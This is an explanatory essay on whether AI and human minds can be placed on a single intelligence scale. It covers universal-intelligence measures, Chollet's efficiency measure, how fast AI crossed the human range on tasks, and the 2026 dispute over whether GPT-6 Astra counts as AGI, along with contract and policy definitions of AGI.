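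Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much damage a bad choice of reference machine can do. They took an arbitrary fixed behaviour, such as always pressing the same button, and constructed a reference machine that gives great weight to a world where any other behaviour leads to zero reward forever. An AIXI agent that starts from this machine will keep pressing the button unless it already expects very little reward from doing so. It never learns that the penalty isn't real, because it never tries anything else. A predictor doesn't get stuck like this, since it sees the right answer whatever it guessed.

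With a suitable choice of reference machine, any agent that a computer could run can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and an AIXI designed for a different machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

The button-pressing machine is an unreasonable choice, so a defender could ask for a more natural one. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), discusses requiring a machine that is easy to simulate on some standard machine, but somebody would still have to choose the standard machine. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate version of AIXI on it. That sounds sensible, but people's interests would then set the weights.

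Dominance can't replace the weights either. Leike and Hutter prove that if every computable environment counts, no agent dominates any other, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards exactly what it does. For example, GPT-4 would beat GPT-5 in an environment that rewarded wrong answers to mathematics questions. That task is unimportant, but ranking even these two models by dominance requires excluding tasks like it.

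### Measuring how efficiently a mind learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who devised the first ARC puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across some range of tasks. His measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had and how different the new tasks are from the old ones. He thinks performance is the wrong thing to measure, because with enough practice or built-in knowledge, a system can become highly skilled at a task without being able to do anything new.

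Suppose Vera and Omar take up the same board game with the same background knowledge. Vera becomes a good club player after 20 games. Omar is slightly better, but he has played 2,000. A test of performance ranks Omar first, but Chollet's measure ranks Vera first because she needed far fewer games to reach a similar level.

Legg and Hutter discuss a similar puzzle, whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child may learn faster, but the adult can do far more. Their formula adds up rewards over time, so it favours fast learners to some extent. But unlike Chollet's measure, it gives the same credit to an agent that started out knowing what to do.

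Chollet's measure is hard to apply fully to today's AI. ARC-AGI-3 comes close by counting how many actions a player needs to work out an unfamiliar game, but it doesn't count the vast amount of text and practice a model had before the game began. People also start with a lot of knowledge from evolution and childhood, and nobody knows how to measure both kinds of preparation in the same units. Chollet's answer is to build tests that require only a small set of basic knowledge that people and machines can share.

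*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test might measure a talent for one kind of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. A retired judge who learns slowly but gives excellent advice seems intelligent in a way the measure misses.

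Chollet's approach also depends on a choice of tasks. He says that any measure of intelligence applies only to some range of tasks, and that general AI should be compared with humans.

### Is every set of weights arbitrary?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there are no correct weights for combining different abilities into a single measure of intelligence. To build such a scale, we would have to sort all mental tasks into types, decide how much each type matters, score a system on each and combine the scores. We might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but someone who made slightly different, equally reasonable choices could get a very different number.

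They think there is no good way to choose the tasks for ranking minds. If we use the tasks that people care about, we favour our own species. If we try to make a neutral list, we will either fail or produce several equally plausible lists that rank minds differently. Chollet's formula has the first problem because it accepts a human-centred range of tasks. Legg and Hutter's is meant to be neutral, but it has the second problem because its ranking depends on the choice of reference machine.

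*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues mathematically that a system can be general only relative to a particular mix of tasks, and that a tiny change in the mix can make it lose the label. Suppose an AGI must succeed at 95% of tasks, and a system succeeds at 95.4%. If we replace 1% of the tasks, chosen at random, with ones it always fails, its success rate falls to about 94.4% and it is no longer an AGI. It loses the label because of the pass mark, even though its success rate has fallen by only about one percentage point, so the result is a better argument against treating AGI as a sharp threshold than against giving systems scores at all.

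The technology writer Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, goes further and calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He challenges readers to rank eight animals, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla, by intelligence. He thinks nobody can, because a mind has many different abilities rather than a single one that varies in strength. A squirrel can remember where it put thousands of acorns, for example, but is much worse than humans at most other things.

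Comparisons between minds can be meaningful even though Kelly is right that intelligence has many dimensions. If one car is faster, more comfortable and cheaper to run than another, we can call it better by those standards without a formula. In the same way, we could clearly call a system "smarter than humans" if it beat people at every mental task anyone cared about.

Kelly also argues that no such system will exist, because engineers always have to make trade-offs. He accepts that AI will exceed us in many dimensions, but doubts that any one system will be better than us at everything we do. After two centuries of industry, machines as a group can outrun us, lift more and cut more precisely, yet no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

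The evidence for this prediction about technology is mixed so far. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 on seven measures and no lower on the other three. Trade-offs matter most when resources are fixed, but AI companies keep adding computing power. An AI system can also contain several specialists and use whichever suits the task. In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that AI could combine many separate abilities this way, while people can't easily transfer their skills to one another.

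### Rankings that don't depend on exact weights

People can sometimes agree on a ranking without agreeing on the weights. Consider three systems with scores out of 100:

| System | Mathematics | Writing | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 90 | 50 |

C dominates B, so those two are easy to rank. A doesn't dominate B, because B has the better memory, but a weighted average puts A ahead of B unless memory gets at least two-thirds of the total weight. Two people could disagree strongly about how much mathematics matters and still both rank A above B.

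A and C are harder to compare. A ranks higher if mathematics gets more than a quarter of the weight, and C ranks higher if it gets less. Both weightings are reasonable, so the scores alone don't determine which is more intelligent. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order, because it ranks some pairs but not others.

Both supporters and critics of a single scale say that some comparisons hold on almost any reasonable metric. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote Bostrom's 2014 remark that the best AI was far below people "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". They also say that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Their argument shows that an exact score is arbitrary, but it doesn't rule out comparisons that hold under every sensible weighting.

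People can still disagree about which weightings are sensible. Yampolskiy suggested in 2020 that AI was already smarter than any human if we average over all possible problems, though he admitted this was somewhat controversial. His metric includes a huge number of problems that no person would ever want to solve, so Bostrom presumably wouldn't have called it reasonable.

The AI models of late 2026 are hard to rank against people because neither is better at everything. The best models are far ahead of almost everyone at mathematics but worse than people at choosing between research proposals, so the overall ranking depends on how much we value each ability. A person still ranks above a calculator under any sensible weighting of abilities.

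### Are people general?

AGI usually means AI that is general in the way people are, but some researchers deny that people are general. On a podcast in December 2025, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun called general intelligence "complete BS". He argued that human intelligence is highly specialized and that our sense of being general is an illusion, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

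Yampolskiy quotes an earlier thought experiment in which LeCun imagines a surgeon installing a device that permanently shuffles the million or so nerve fibres carrying signals from each eye to the brain. The brain would still receive all the same information, but signals from neighbouring points in the image would no longer arrive next to each other. LeCun thinks nobody could learn to see normally this way, even from infancy.

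If he is right, human vision relies on built-in expectations about how images are arranged. A learner without those expectations would find the shuffled image no harder than the original, though it might learn to see more slowly than a normal child.

Yampolskiy calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. AI programs have learned to predict a person's age, sex and smoking habits from a photograph of the back of the eye, and he believes that people can't do this. By his definition, a human-level AI wouldn't be an AGI, and an AGI would be superintelligent.

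Chollet, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, helps explain the dispute by distinguishing "generality", which covers the tasks within human experience, from "universality", which would cover any task that anyone could practically tackle in our universe. People have a lot of generality but little universality. LeCun's examples show that we aren't universal, but people can still solve a far wider range of problems than any other species, so the examples don't show that our breadth is an illusion. LeCun is right, though, that people easily overlook the tasks they can't do.

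*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proposes aiming instead for AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we do and can also fill gaps where we have no skill. This goal drops the word "general" but keeps the comparison with people. Somebody also has to decide which tasks are important, so the problem of choosing weights remains.

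### An order doesn't give distances

Even if everybody agreed on how to rank minds, the ranking wouldn't show how far apart they were. The finishing order of a race doesn't show whether the winner was ahead by a second or an hour. Measuring distances requires a scale with equal steps, such as a thermometer's, where going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as from 20 to 30.

A 2026 essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no current measure of AI capability shows how much more capable one system is than another. If one student gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be silly to call her 50% better.

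The essay's best example compares models by the length of task they can complete in half their attempts, measured by how long the task takes people. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, reached 719. If capability grew in proportion to minutes, this one update would be a bigger advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 looks much smaller if we count doublings of task length instead of minutes. Task length rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 293 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is about 6.2 doublings, and Opus 4.6 adds another 1.3. Both measures put the three models in the same order, but the step to Opus 4.6 is the largest advance ever if measured in minutes, and about a fifth as large as the advance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 if measured in doublings.

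Counting doublings of task time, rather than minutes, may be closer to what people mean by ability. The essay suggests that the time a person needs tends to grow exponentially as tasks get harder, so a steady improvement in ability would look like exponential growth in minutes. This is an interpretation, and the data fit both descriptions.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same weakness. It turns benchmark scores into distances by assuming that scores rise along a particular S-shaped curve as capability grows. When Epoch AI's researchers tried a straight line with a floor and a ceiling instead, it fitted the data about equally well. The two versions would rank most models similarly but put different gaps between them. The choice of benchmarks can also change the apparent speed of progress. The index shows AI speeding up in 2024, around when companies released reasoning models and researchers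 introduced many new reasoning tests.

This matters especially for the top tier. A ranking is enough to call a system better than people, but we need to measure distances to say that it "far exceeds" them or that intelligence is growing exponentially. One solution is to measure the gap in something concrete, as Genewein and colleagues do when they compare ASI with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. The essay likewise recommends arguing about specific effects where possible, and treats economic measures as the least bad summary.

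We can also compare some distances roughly without a precise scale. The essay notes that the United States is much closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is, although nobody has an exact unit of democracy. Most people would similarly agree that a honeybee and a human are further apart in problem-solving than two humans are.

A proper scale may still be possible. Early thermometers gave different readings because mercury and alcohol expand differently as they warm. Physicists eventually developed a theory of heat that gave them a temperature scale independent of any particular liquid. A theory of intelligence might provide a similar scale for minds, but Legg and Hutter's formula can't yet do so because its scores depend on the choice of reference machine.

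## Must AI pass through a human-level stage to become superhuman?

Finally, the single-scale view holds that AI will reach human level before it becomes superhuman, and that human-level AI therefore gives people some warning of superhuman AI.

On a single task with a single score, an AI almost has to pass through a human-level stage to become superhuman. A program that improves in small steps from worse than every human player to better than every human player must at some point play about as well as a person. It can skip that stage only if one version is worse than every human player and the next is better than all of them. We can't infer from this how long the stage would last, and one that lasted a weekend would give very little warning.

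### How long past crossings took

Researchers at AI Impacts looked up how long AI took to cross all or part of the human range on several tasks.

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best person, 2006 | About 49 |
| Checkers | Beginner, about 1956 | Above the best person, 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner, by 1987 | Above the best person, 2017 | Over 30 |
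| StarCraft (a video game) | Beginner, 1998 | High professional, 2018 | About 20 |
| Spotting diabetic eye disease | Just below expert | Expert | About 10 |
| Naming objects in photographs | Untrained person, about 2012 | Trained person, about 2015 | 3 |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) says AI finished crossing that range in 2006, when a program called Rybka reached a rating of 2902, higher than any person had achieved by 2020. The paper doesn't use Deep Blue's famous win in 1997, since a player can win a match without being stronger overall.

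Chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year while passing through the human range, and about 47 a year over the next 14 years. Their progress did not slow or speed up sharply when they reached the human level. The starting rating of 800 is only a rough estimate, so the two rates may be further apart.

The other starting and ending points are also approximate. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, warns that early Go programs are poorly documented because they didn't play in tournaments. Grace (2020) can say only that checkers programs reached beginner level between about 1956 and 1961. Korzekwa (2020) lists the StarCraft crossing as ending at superhuman level, but AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) describes the same end point as high professional play.

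The last two rows of the table cover only part of the human range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* found that automated systems had no beginner stage. They started just below the experts but still took ten years to catch up. By contrast, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) found that image recognition programs took more than 14 years to match an untrained person and only three more to match a trained one.

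Some recent crossings of the human range have been much faster. GPT-4, released in 2023, earned 4 points out of 10 for mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-part test. By autumn 2026, AI was proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. On ConceptARC's visual puzzles, models went from far below the average person to slightly above in about two years. On ARC-AGI-3's games, the best model scored 0.5% in March 2026, and by September GPT-6 Astra was using fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, as AGI Society reports.

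The two puzzle crossings look short partly because they cover less of the human range. The puzzle scores compare AI with fairly typical people, while chess programs had to get from beginner to world champion. The mathematics crossing, however, covers much of the human range and took less than four years.

Faster growth in computing power probably explains some of the change. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, which is roughly a 400-million-fold increase over the 49 years that chess took. They estimate that "effective" computing power, which also counts higher spending and better algorithms, now grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a 400-million-fold increase takes less than nine years. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the chess figure leaves out the improvements programmers made to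 their software.

Other abilities are improving more slowly or not at all. AI agents are still below the professional level at freelance projects. Models have shown no sign of improving at judging research proposals, so nobody can say when or how fast they will cross the human range there.

### From mouse to Einstein

Long before these results, some writers expected AI to pass through the human range very quickly. In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on Read the Sequences, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky drew two versions of the scale of intelligence. The everyday version runs from the village idiot to Einstein, since humans are the only minds we deal with socially. On the version Yudkowsky prefers, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the low end, and the scale continues far beyond Einstein.

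Yudkowsky bases his argument on how brains are built. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and their brains differ at most by what he calls "engine tweaks". A chimpanzee's brain differs from theirs far more. He recalls that when he showed the chart at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

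In a TED talk quoted by CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, Bostrom used this picture to forecast that AI would reach human level but not stop there. He imagined that AI would take many years of hard work to reach a mouse's level, many more to reach a chimpanzee's, and more still to reach the village idiot's. A few moments later, it would surpass the physicist Ed Witten.

Bostrom's forecast of how long engineers will need assumes that smaller changes in brain design take less time to make. Yudkowsky's chart shows only the distances between designs, and a small change can take a long time to find.

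*Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) argues against this assumption with an analogy. Suppose you have a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical, but some go hundreds of miles per hour and others barely crawl. You are building your own car, which can't yet keep up with the slowest of them. If it reaches two miles per hour, that doesn't mean it will soon go hundreds. A slow rocket car may only need its fuel tank repaired, because somebody has already done nearly all the work of designing a fast car.

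People may differ in the same way. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation in human intelligence, then the cleverest people have the same design as everyone else, with fewer faults. An engineer who built something as capable as a severely impaired person wouldn't necessarily have the design for a healthy one. Grace adds that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living person's, yet AI became more capable than a dead person years ago without then quickly surpassing living people.

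The similarity of human brains is therefore poor evidence that AI will cross the human range quickly, though the crossing could still be quick.

A separate objection is that people's abilities vary enormously. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 finding that the most productive scientists in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. All these people were already skilled enough to enter their field. Runners have nearly identical bodies, yet the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners.

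Differences in output may come from practice or from several separate skills, as AI Impacts acknowledges. Like benchmark scores, they also don't measure how far apart two minds are. The historical cases avoid that problem because we can measure the human range by the years of engineering it took AI to cross it. Decades of work on chess, checkers and Go are hard to reconcile with a range so narrow that AI would pass through it in moments.

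The Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) treats the explanation from mutations as unsatisfactory, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably greater than that between an average person and Einstein. But it also points out that mice can't play chess.

Distinguishing newer skills such as chess from older ones such as seeing and walking may be the best way to reconcile the two sides. Chess has no mouse level or chimpanzee level, and the first complete chess program played about as well as a human beginner. The human range therefore covers nearly the whole distance from not playing at all to playing like a champion. For older skills, other animals occupy much of the scale below us, and most people perform about equally well, as Erdil pointed out. A robot might take decades to walk as well as a goat and then overtake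 nearly every person within a year or two. Image recognition fits this pattern, since programs took a long time to reach the human range and a short time to cross it, but one example is weak evidence.

Mathematics is a recent skill with a very wide human range, yet AI went from patchy performance to record-breaking proofs in less than four years. Bostrom's forecast that AI would pass quickly through the human level therefore looks better now than it did when board games were the main evidence. The change was still not instantaneous, and large increases in funding and computing power may explain its speed better than a narrow human range does.

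### Above people without ever being like them

An AI system has many abilities, and these can cross the human range at different times. The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for AI that far exceeds people at some things and falls far below them at others. According to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, she includes chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can do much more than a chess program but still fail at some things that ordinary adults find basic. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call their own, related idea "strange intelligence", and note that many autistic people object to the stereotype behind the word "savant".

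Schneider reserves "strict AGI" for a system whose behaviour on ordinary mental tasks is indistinguishable from a normal person's. To make a chatbot meet that standard, its makers would have to fix its weaknesses and also "dumb down" its strengths. They have little reason to do this if they want a more capable system, so superintelligence could arrive without any strict AGI before it. Schneider warns that people who expect an AI that acts just like us to come first might be caught off guard.

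Even if all minds did fit on one scale, AI could become superhuman without matching people ability by ability, though it would have to match them overall at some point. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare AI to a hiker, who must pass the three-quarter mark to reach a summit but needn't take the same path as other hikers. They doubt, however, that there is a single summit.

Suppose a typical adult scores 50 for each of three abilities, and nearly all adults score between 40 and 60. An AI system improves like this:

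| Year | Mathematics | Writing | Planning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| 3 | 100 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 4 | 130 | 80 | 15 | 75 |
| 5 | 160 | 110 | 30 | 100 |
| 6 | 190 | 140 | 90 | 140 |

By year 6, the system is well above the typical adult at everything. Each ability passed through the human range, but no two were in it at the same time. In year 3, the system's average score is exactly human-level, but it is twice as good as the typical adult at mathematics and a fifth as good at planning, a combination no human has.

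If we rank by dominance, the system is below the typical adult in year 1 and above them in year 6. For about four years in between, each is better than the other at something, so neither ranks higher. If scores rise steadily between the dates in the table, planning reaches 50 about a third of the way through year 5. By then the system scores 170 for mathematics and 120 for writing, so it is already far ahead of people at most things when it first matches them at everything.

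Grace made this point in 2015, noting that any human-level AI built then would have been much better than people at arithmetic. She wrote that "human-level" suggests a machine that competes with people on even terms, although the machine would be what we'd usually call extremely superhuman. Some developers also expect AGI to have uneven abilities. In a 2026 podcast summarized in StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman predicted an AGI that could do almost any intellectual task on a computer but was "still going to be jagged".

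AI abilities tend to rise together, and they do so in this example too. If we treat the six years as six models, the correlations between the three abilities range from 0.80 to 0.97. AI models can therefore share a strong general factor even if none of them ever resembles a person. A human-like stage would require the abilities to reach the human range at about the same time, which is a much stronger condition.

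A human-like stage is still possible despite this example. A company could build a system that imitates an ordinary person, weaknesses included, if customers wanted one, but nobody has to do that before building superhuman AI. Genewein and colleagues similarly question whether the arrival of human-level AI would bring one great change. They think a series of transformations is more likely if progress keeps accelerating.

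### Did AGI arrive in September 2026?

Three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, Huang declared that AGI had arrived. Brockman had already spoken of "the AGI era" and suggested that people might look back on this as the time when AGI was created.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman praised Alan Turing for replacing the undefined word "intelligent" with a test that a machine could pass or fail. Neither he nor Huang offered such a test for AGI.

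Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that in March Huang defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company and said that AI had achieved it. Huang's September post didn't mention this standard. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that this was "a hypothetical" until someone saw an AI agent, or one person with a model, do it.

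The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He plainly did, since Astra had been trained on Nvidia's chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he promised hundreds of thousands more chips in the same announcement, the same day OpenAI's own chief scientist called for extreme caution. The incentive is a good reason to ask Huang for evidence, but it doesn't show that he was wrong.

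AGI Society tried to supply the missing test by comparing Astra's results with the tests researchers had proposed over the years, but concluded that no generally accepted test exists. The proposals include Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation; the Nilsson Employment Test, which measures whether machines can do the jobs people do; and the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Even a very intelligent chatbot can't attempt the coffee test without a body.

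For some tests, AGI Society had evidence only from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tried Astra on other tests. Astra's near-perfect result on one setup of ARC-AGI-3 didn't settle whether it was AGI, because the organization that runs the ARC-AGI-3 games warns that mastering them doesn't prove AGI.

Marcus pointed to a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They had agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Roytburg gives three examples: laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. The first two are reasonable tests of whether AI can do what people do. The third is a better test of whether AI can match the best people, because hardly any well-educated adults could pass it.

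The economist Basil Halperin also thought that AI had "absolutely" not reached the level of a well-educated adult. He said he had asked a model to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify, and it succeeded only after he had supervised it for three hours. But he had used GPT-5.6, an older model than Astra, so his trial is weak evidence about Huang's claim.

Halperin suggested looking at financial markets instead. If investors expected AI to greatly speed up economic growth, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. He cited research by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi that found long-term government bond yields had fallen slightly, on average, around major model releases. This is decent evidence that investors weren't expecting explosive growth, but weaker evidence about AGI, since a system could match an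 educated adult and still take years to change the economy.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks that AGI arrived years before Astra. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser's September 2026 article in *Scientific American*, quotes him as saying that "we got AGI when we started to have language". The first large language models could barely write, but they could attempt an open-ended range of tasks they had not been trained to do. On this view, AI became general while it was still far below human level, which does not follow the order of the usual three stages.

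Other pioneers of the field doubt that AGI has arrived. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objected that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the entire internet. Goertzel was comparing Astra with himself, an accomplished scientist, and a system can fall short of him while outperforming most people. Bach was judging how efficiently a system learns, so a system could do everything an expert does and still not meet his standard.

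These people disagree much less about what Astra can do than about what it must do to count as AGI. In the three-ability example, they could all describe the system correctly and still announce AGI in different years. Agüera y Arcas could announce it in year 1, when the system can attempt all three tasks. Someone who looks at the average would announce it in year 3, and someone who requires human performance at everything would wait until year 5.

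### When the standards move

Each side of the 2026 dispute accused the other of changing the definition of AGI. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the business consultancy Forrester, says that critics keep shifting the definition towards superintelligence. It notes that Marcus had helped to develop Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, then switched to the list of ten tasks. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus argues that an earlier round of claims succeeds only by giving AGI a different meaning from its historical one.

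Standards have risen in the past. People considered mastery of chess a pinnacle of human intellect until machines mastered it. The computer scientist John McCarthy reputedly complained, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." Musser thinks researchers used to redraw the boundary to keep machines and people apart, whereas the leading companies are now trying to erase it.

Changing a standard for intelligence can be reasonable. Chess looked like a good test of general intelligence because people who play it well can also learn to do many other things. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play superbly without being able to do anything else, so it was sensible to stop using chess as that test.

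A fair revision should explain what the old test failed to measure, and people should be able to pass the new one. A test that most educated adults would fail sets a superhuman standard, even if it is called a test of human-level intelligence. A definition is too loose if a system can meet it while failing at much of what people do, at least if "AGI" is supposed to mean matching them. Writing down the tasks and the pass mark before a system is released, as Marcus and Brundage did, makes it easier to spot when someone raises or lowers the standard.

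Shifting standards also don't prove that there is no human-level stage to reach. A stage can be real even if its boundary is vague. People driving to the Alps may disagree about where the foothills became mountains, but by evening they all agree that they are in the Alps.

This is a good answer to anyone who rejects AGI only because it has no sharp boundary. It is a weaker defense of a separate human-level stage, because uneven abilities are a different problem from a vague boundary. In the three-ability example, the system is clearly below people in year 1 and clearly above them in year 6, but more precise measurement wouldn't reveal a year in between when its abilities were like a person's.

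## What are the three labels still good for, and what could replace them?

For several years, a great deal of money depended on what "AGI" meant. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license "pre-AGI technologies" to it, and Microsoft's commercial rights were to end once AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause's wording from then until its apparent end in April 2026.

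### The contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI's charter supplied the first definition, under which AGI outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. "Most" leaves room for weaknesses, so an uneven system could qualify, depending on how we count work. In an economy with ten occupations, for example, three might account for 60% of all pay. An AI that beats people at those three but can't do the other seven would outperform humans at most work if we count by pay, but not if we count by occupation.

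According to press reports that Willison summarizes, a 2023 agreement used profit as the test instead. OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that could earn the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test is easier to apply to an uneven system because profit is a single number, but it has little to do with generality. A system that could only design drugs might earn enough to pass, and competition might keep prices too low for a system that matched people at everything to do so.

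Under new terms that Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. The terms therefore gave OpenAI a reason to want early verification and Microsoft a reason to want it delayed.

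A panel can settle a dispute between two companies, but its members still need a rule for weighing strengths against weaknesses, and the announcement didn't give one. In the example of a system with three abilities, reasonable people could announce AGI in year 1, year 3 or year 5. If the shared revenue were $1 billion a year, the difference between year 1 and year 5 would be $4 billion.

In April 2026 the companies replaced the AGI condition with fixed dates. Microsoft (2026) announced that the revenue payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Its licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. Brockman confirmed this in September, according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI,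 he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

Siegler thinks "AGI" has become a marketing term, and OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra gives his view some support. OpenAI has its own benchmark of economically valuable work, GDPval, which bears directly on its charter's definition of AGI. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that the launch materials left out GDPval.

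### A ban and a speed limit

The labels still matter in politics. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organization, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, described as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the signatories.

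This definition is easier to apply to an uneven system than most definitions of AGI, because it doesn't require weighting abilities against each other. A system that is worse than people at a substantial share of tasks isn't a superintelligence, however good it is at the rest. The AI systems of late 2026 don't qualify, since they still do worse than professionals on freelance projects.

But the definition may allow systems that its supporters would want to stop. An AI that could out-plan its overseers and break into any computer would be very hard to control, even if it wrote bad poetry and couldn't run a business. A ban on development also has to apply before anyone can test the finished system, so regulators would need something they could measure in advance, such as the computing power used in training. The 2025 contract did this on a small scale, limiting the computing power for Microsoft's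 models if the company used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before the declaration.

In November 2026, Altman and Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). This would be less drastic than a ban, but it requires a way to measure the steps. If a new model is much better at biology but no better at planning, it's unclear whether that counts as a step up. Separate limits for each ability would be easier to enforce.

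### The case for keeping the tiers

Genewein and colleagues defend using the tiers loosely. They treat intelligence as a continuum, with AGI at roughly the level of a median person and ASI far above it, and argue that they can discuss how AI might get from one to the other without exact boundaries. They expect the first AGI to already be superhuman at many tasks. A system that matched experts at everything without surpassing them would fall between their AGI and ASI, but they don't name this level because their questions don't require it.

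Many long-range questions don't depend on exactly when AGI arrives. People can copy an AI exactly, including everything it has learned, and the copies can pool their experience. Genewein and colleagues expect these advantages over people to grow with computing power. A government can prepare for that without knowing whether AGI arrived in 2026 or will arrive in 2029.

"Superhuman" also has a fairly clear meaning, since a system that beat everybody at every mental task would be superhuman under any sensible weighting of the tasks. "Human-level" has no such clear case, because a system could equal people on average while being better at some tasks and worse at others in countless different combinations.

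This is a good defence of "superhuman at everything", but it doesn't justify the other two labels. By an equally strict standard, a pocket calculator isn't subhuman, because people can't match it at arithmetic. That standard puts the calculator and GPT-6 Astra in the same class, neither superhuman nor subhuman. To separate them, we have to judge breadth more loosely, which is easy for the calculator and hard for Astra. The tiers are more useful for discussing a distant future than for describing the systems that companies sell now.

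### Does "superhuman" belittle people?

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Vallor objects to the word "superhuman". To her it means "human, but more so", like Superman, who loves and grieves as well as flying. We don't call a cheetah superhuman, even though it can outrun us. She argues that today's AI has no feelings and no sense of its place in the world, so calling it superhuman implies that being human is only about completing tasks. She particularly dislikes the charter's definition of AGI because it leaves out everything without a market price, such as playing with your child.

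At a conference in September 2023, Vallor asked Bengio how a system without empathy or self-reflection could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. By her account, he asked whether she thought her brain wasn't a machine, and why a silicon machine couldn't perform the same computations. His questions challenge the view that machines could never have human qualities, but they don't address her complaint that people were calling machines "superhuman" when, in her view, those machines lacked such qualities.

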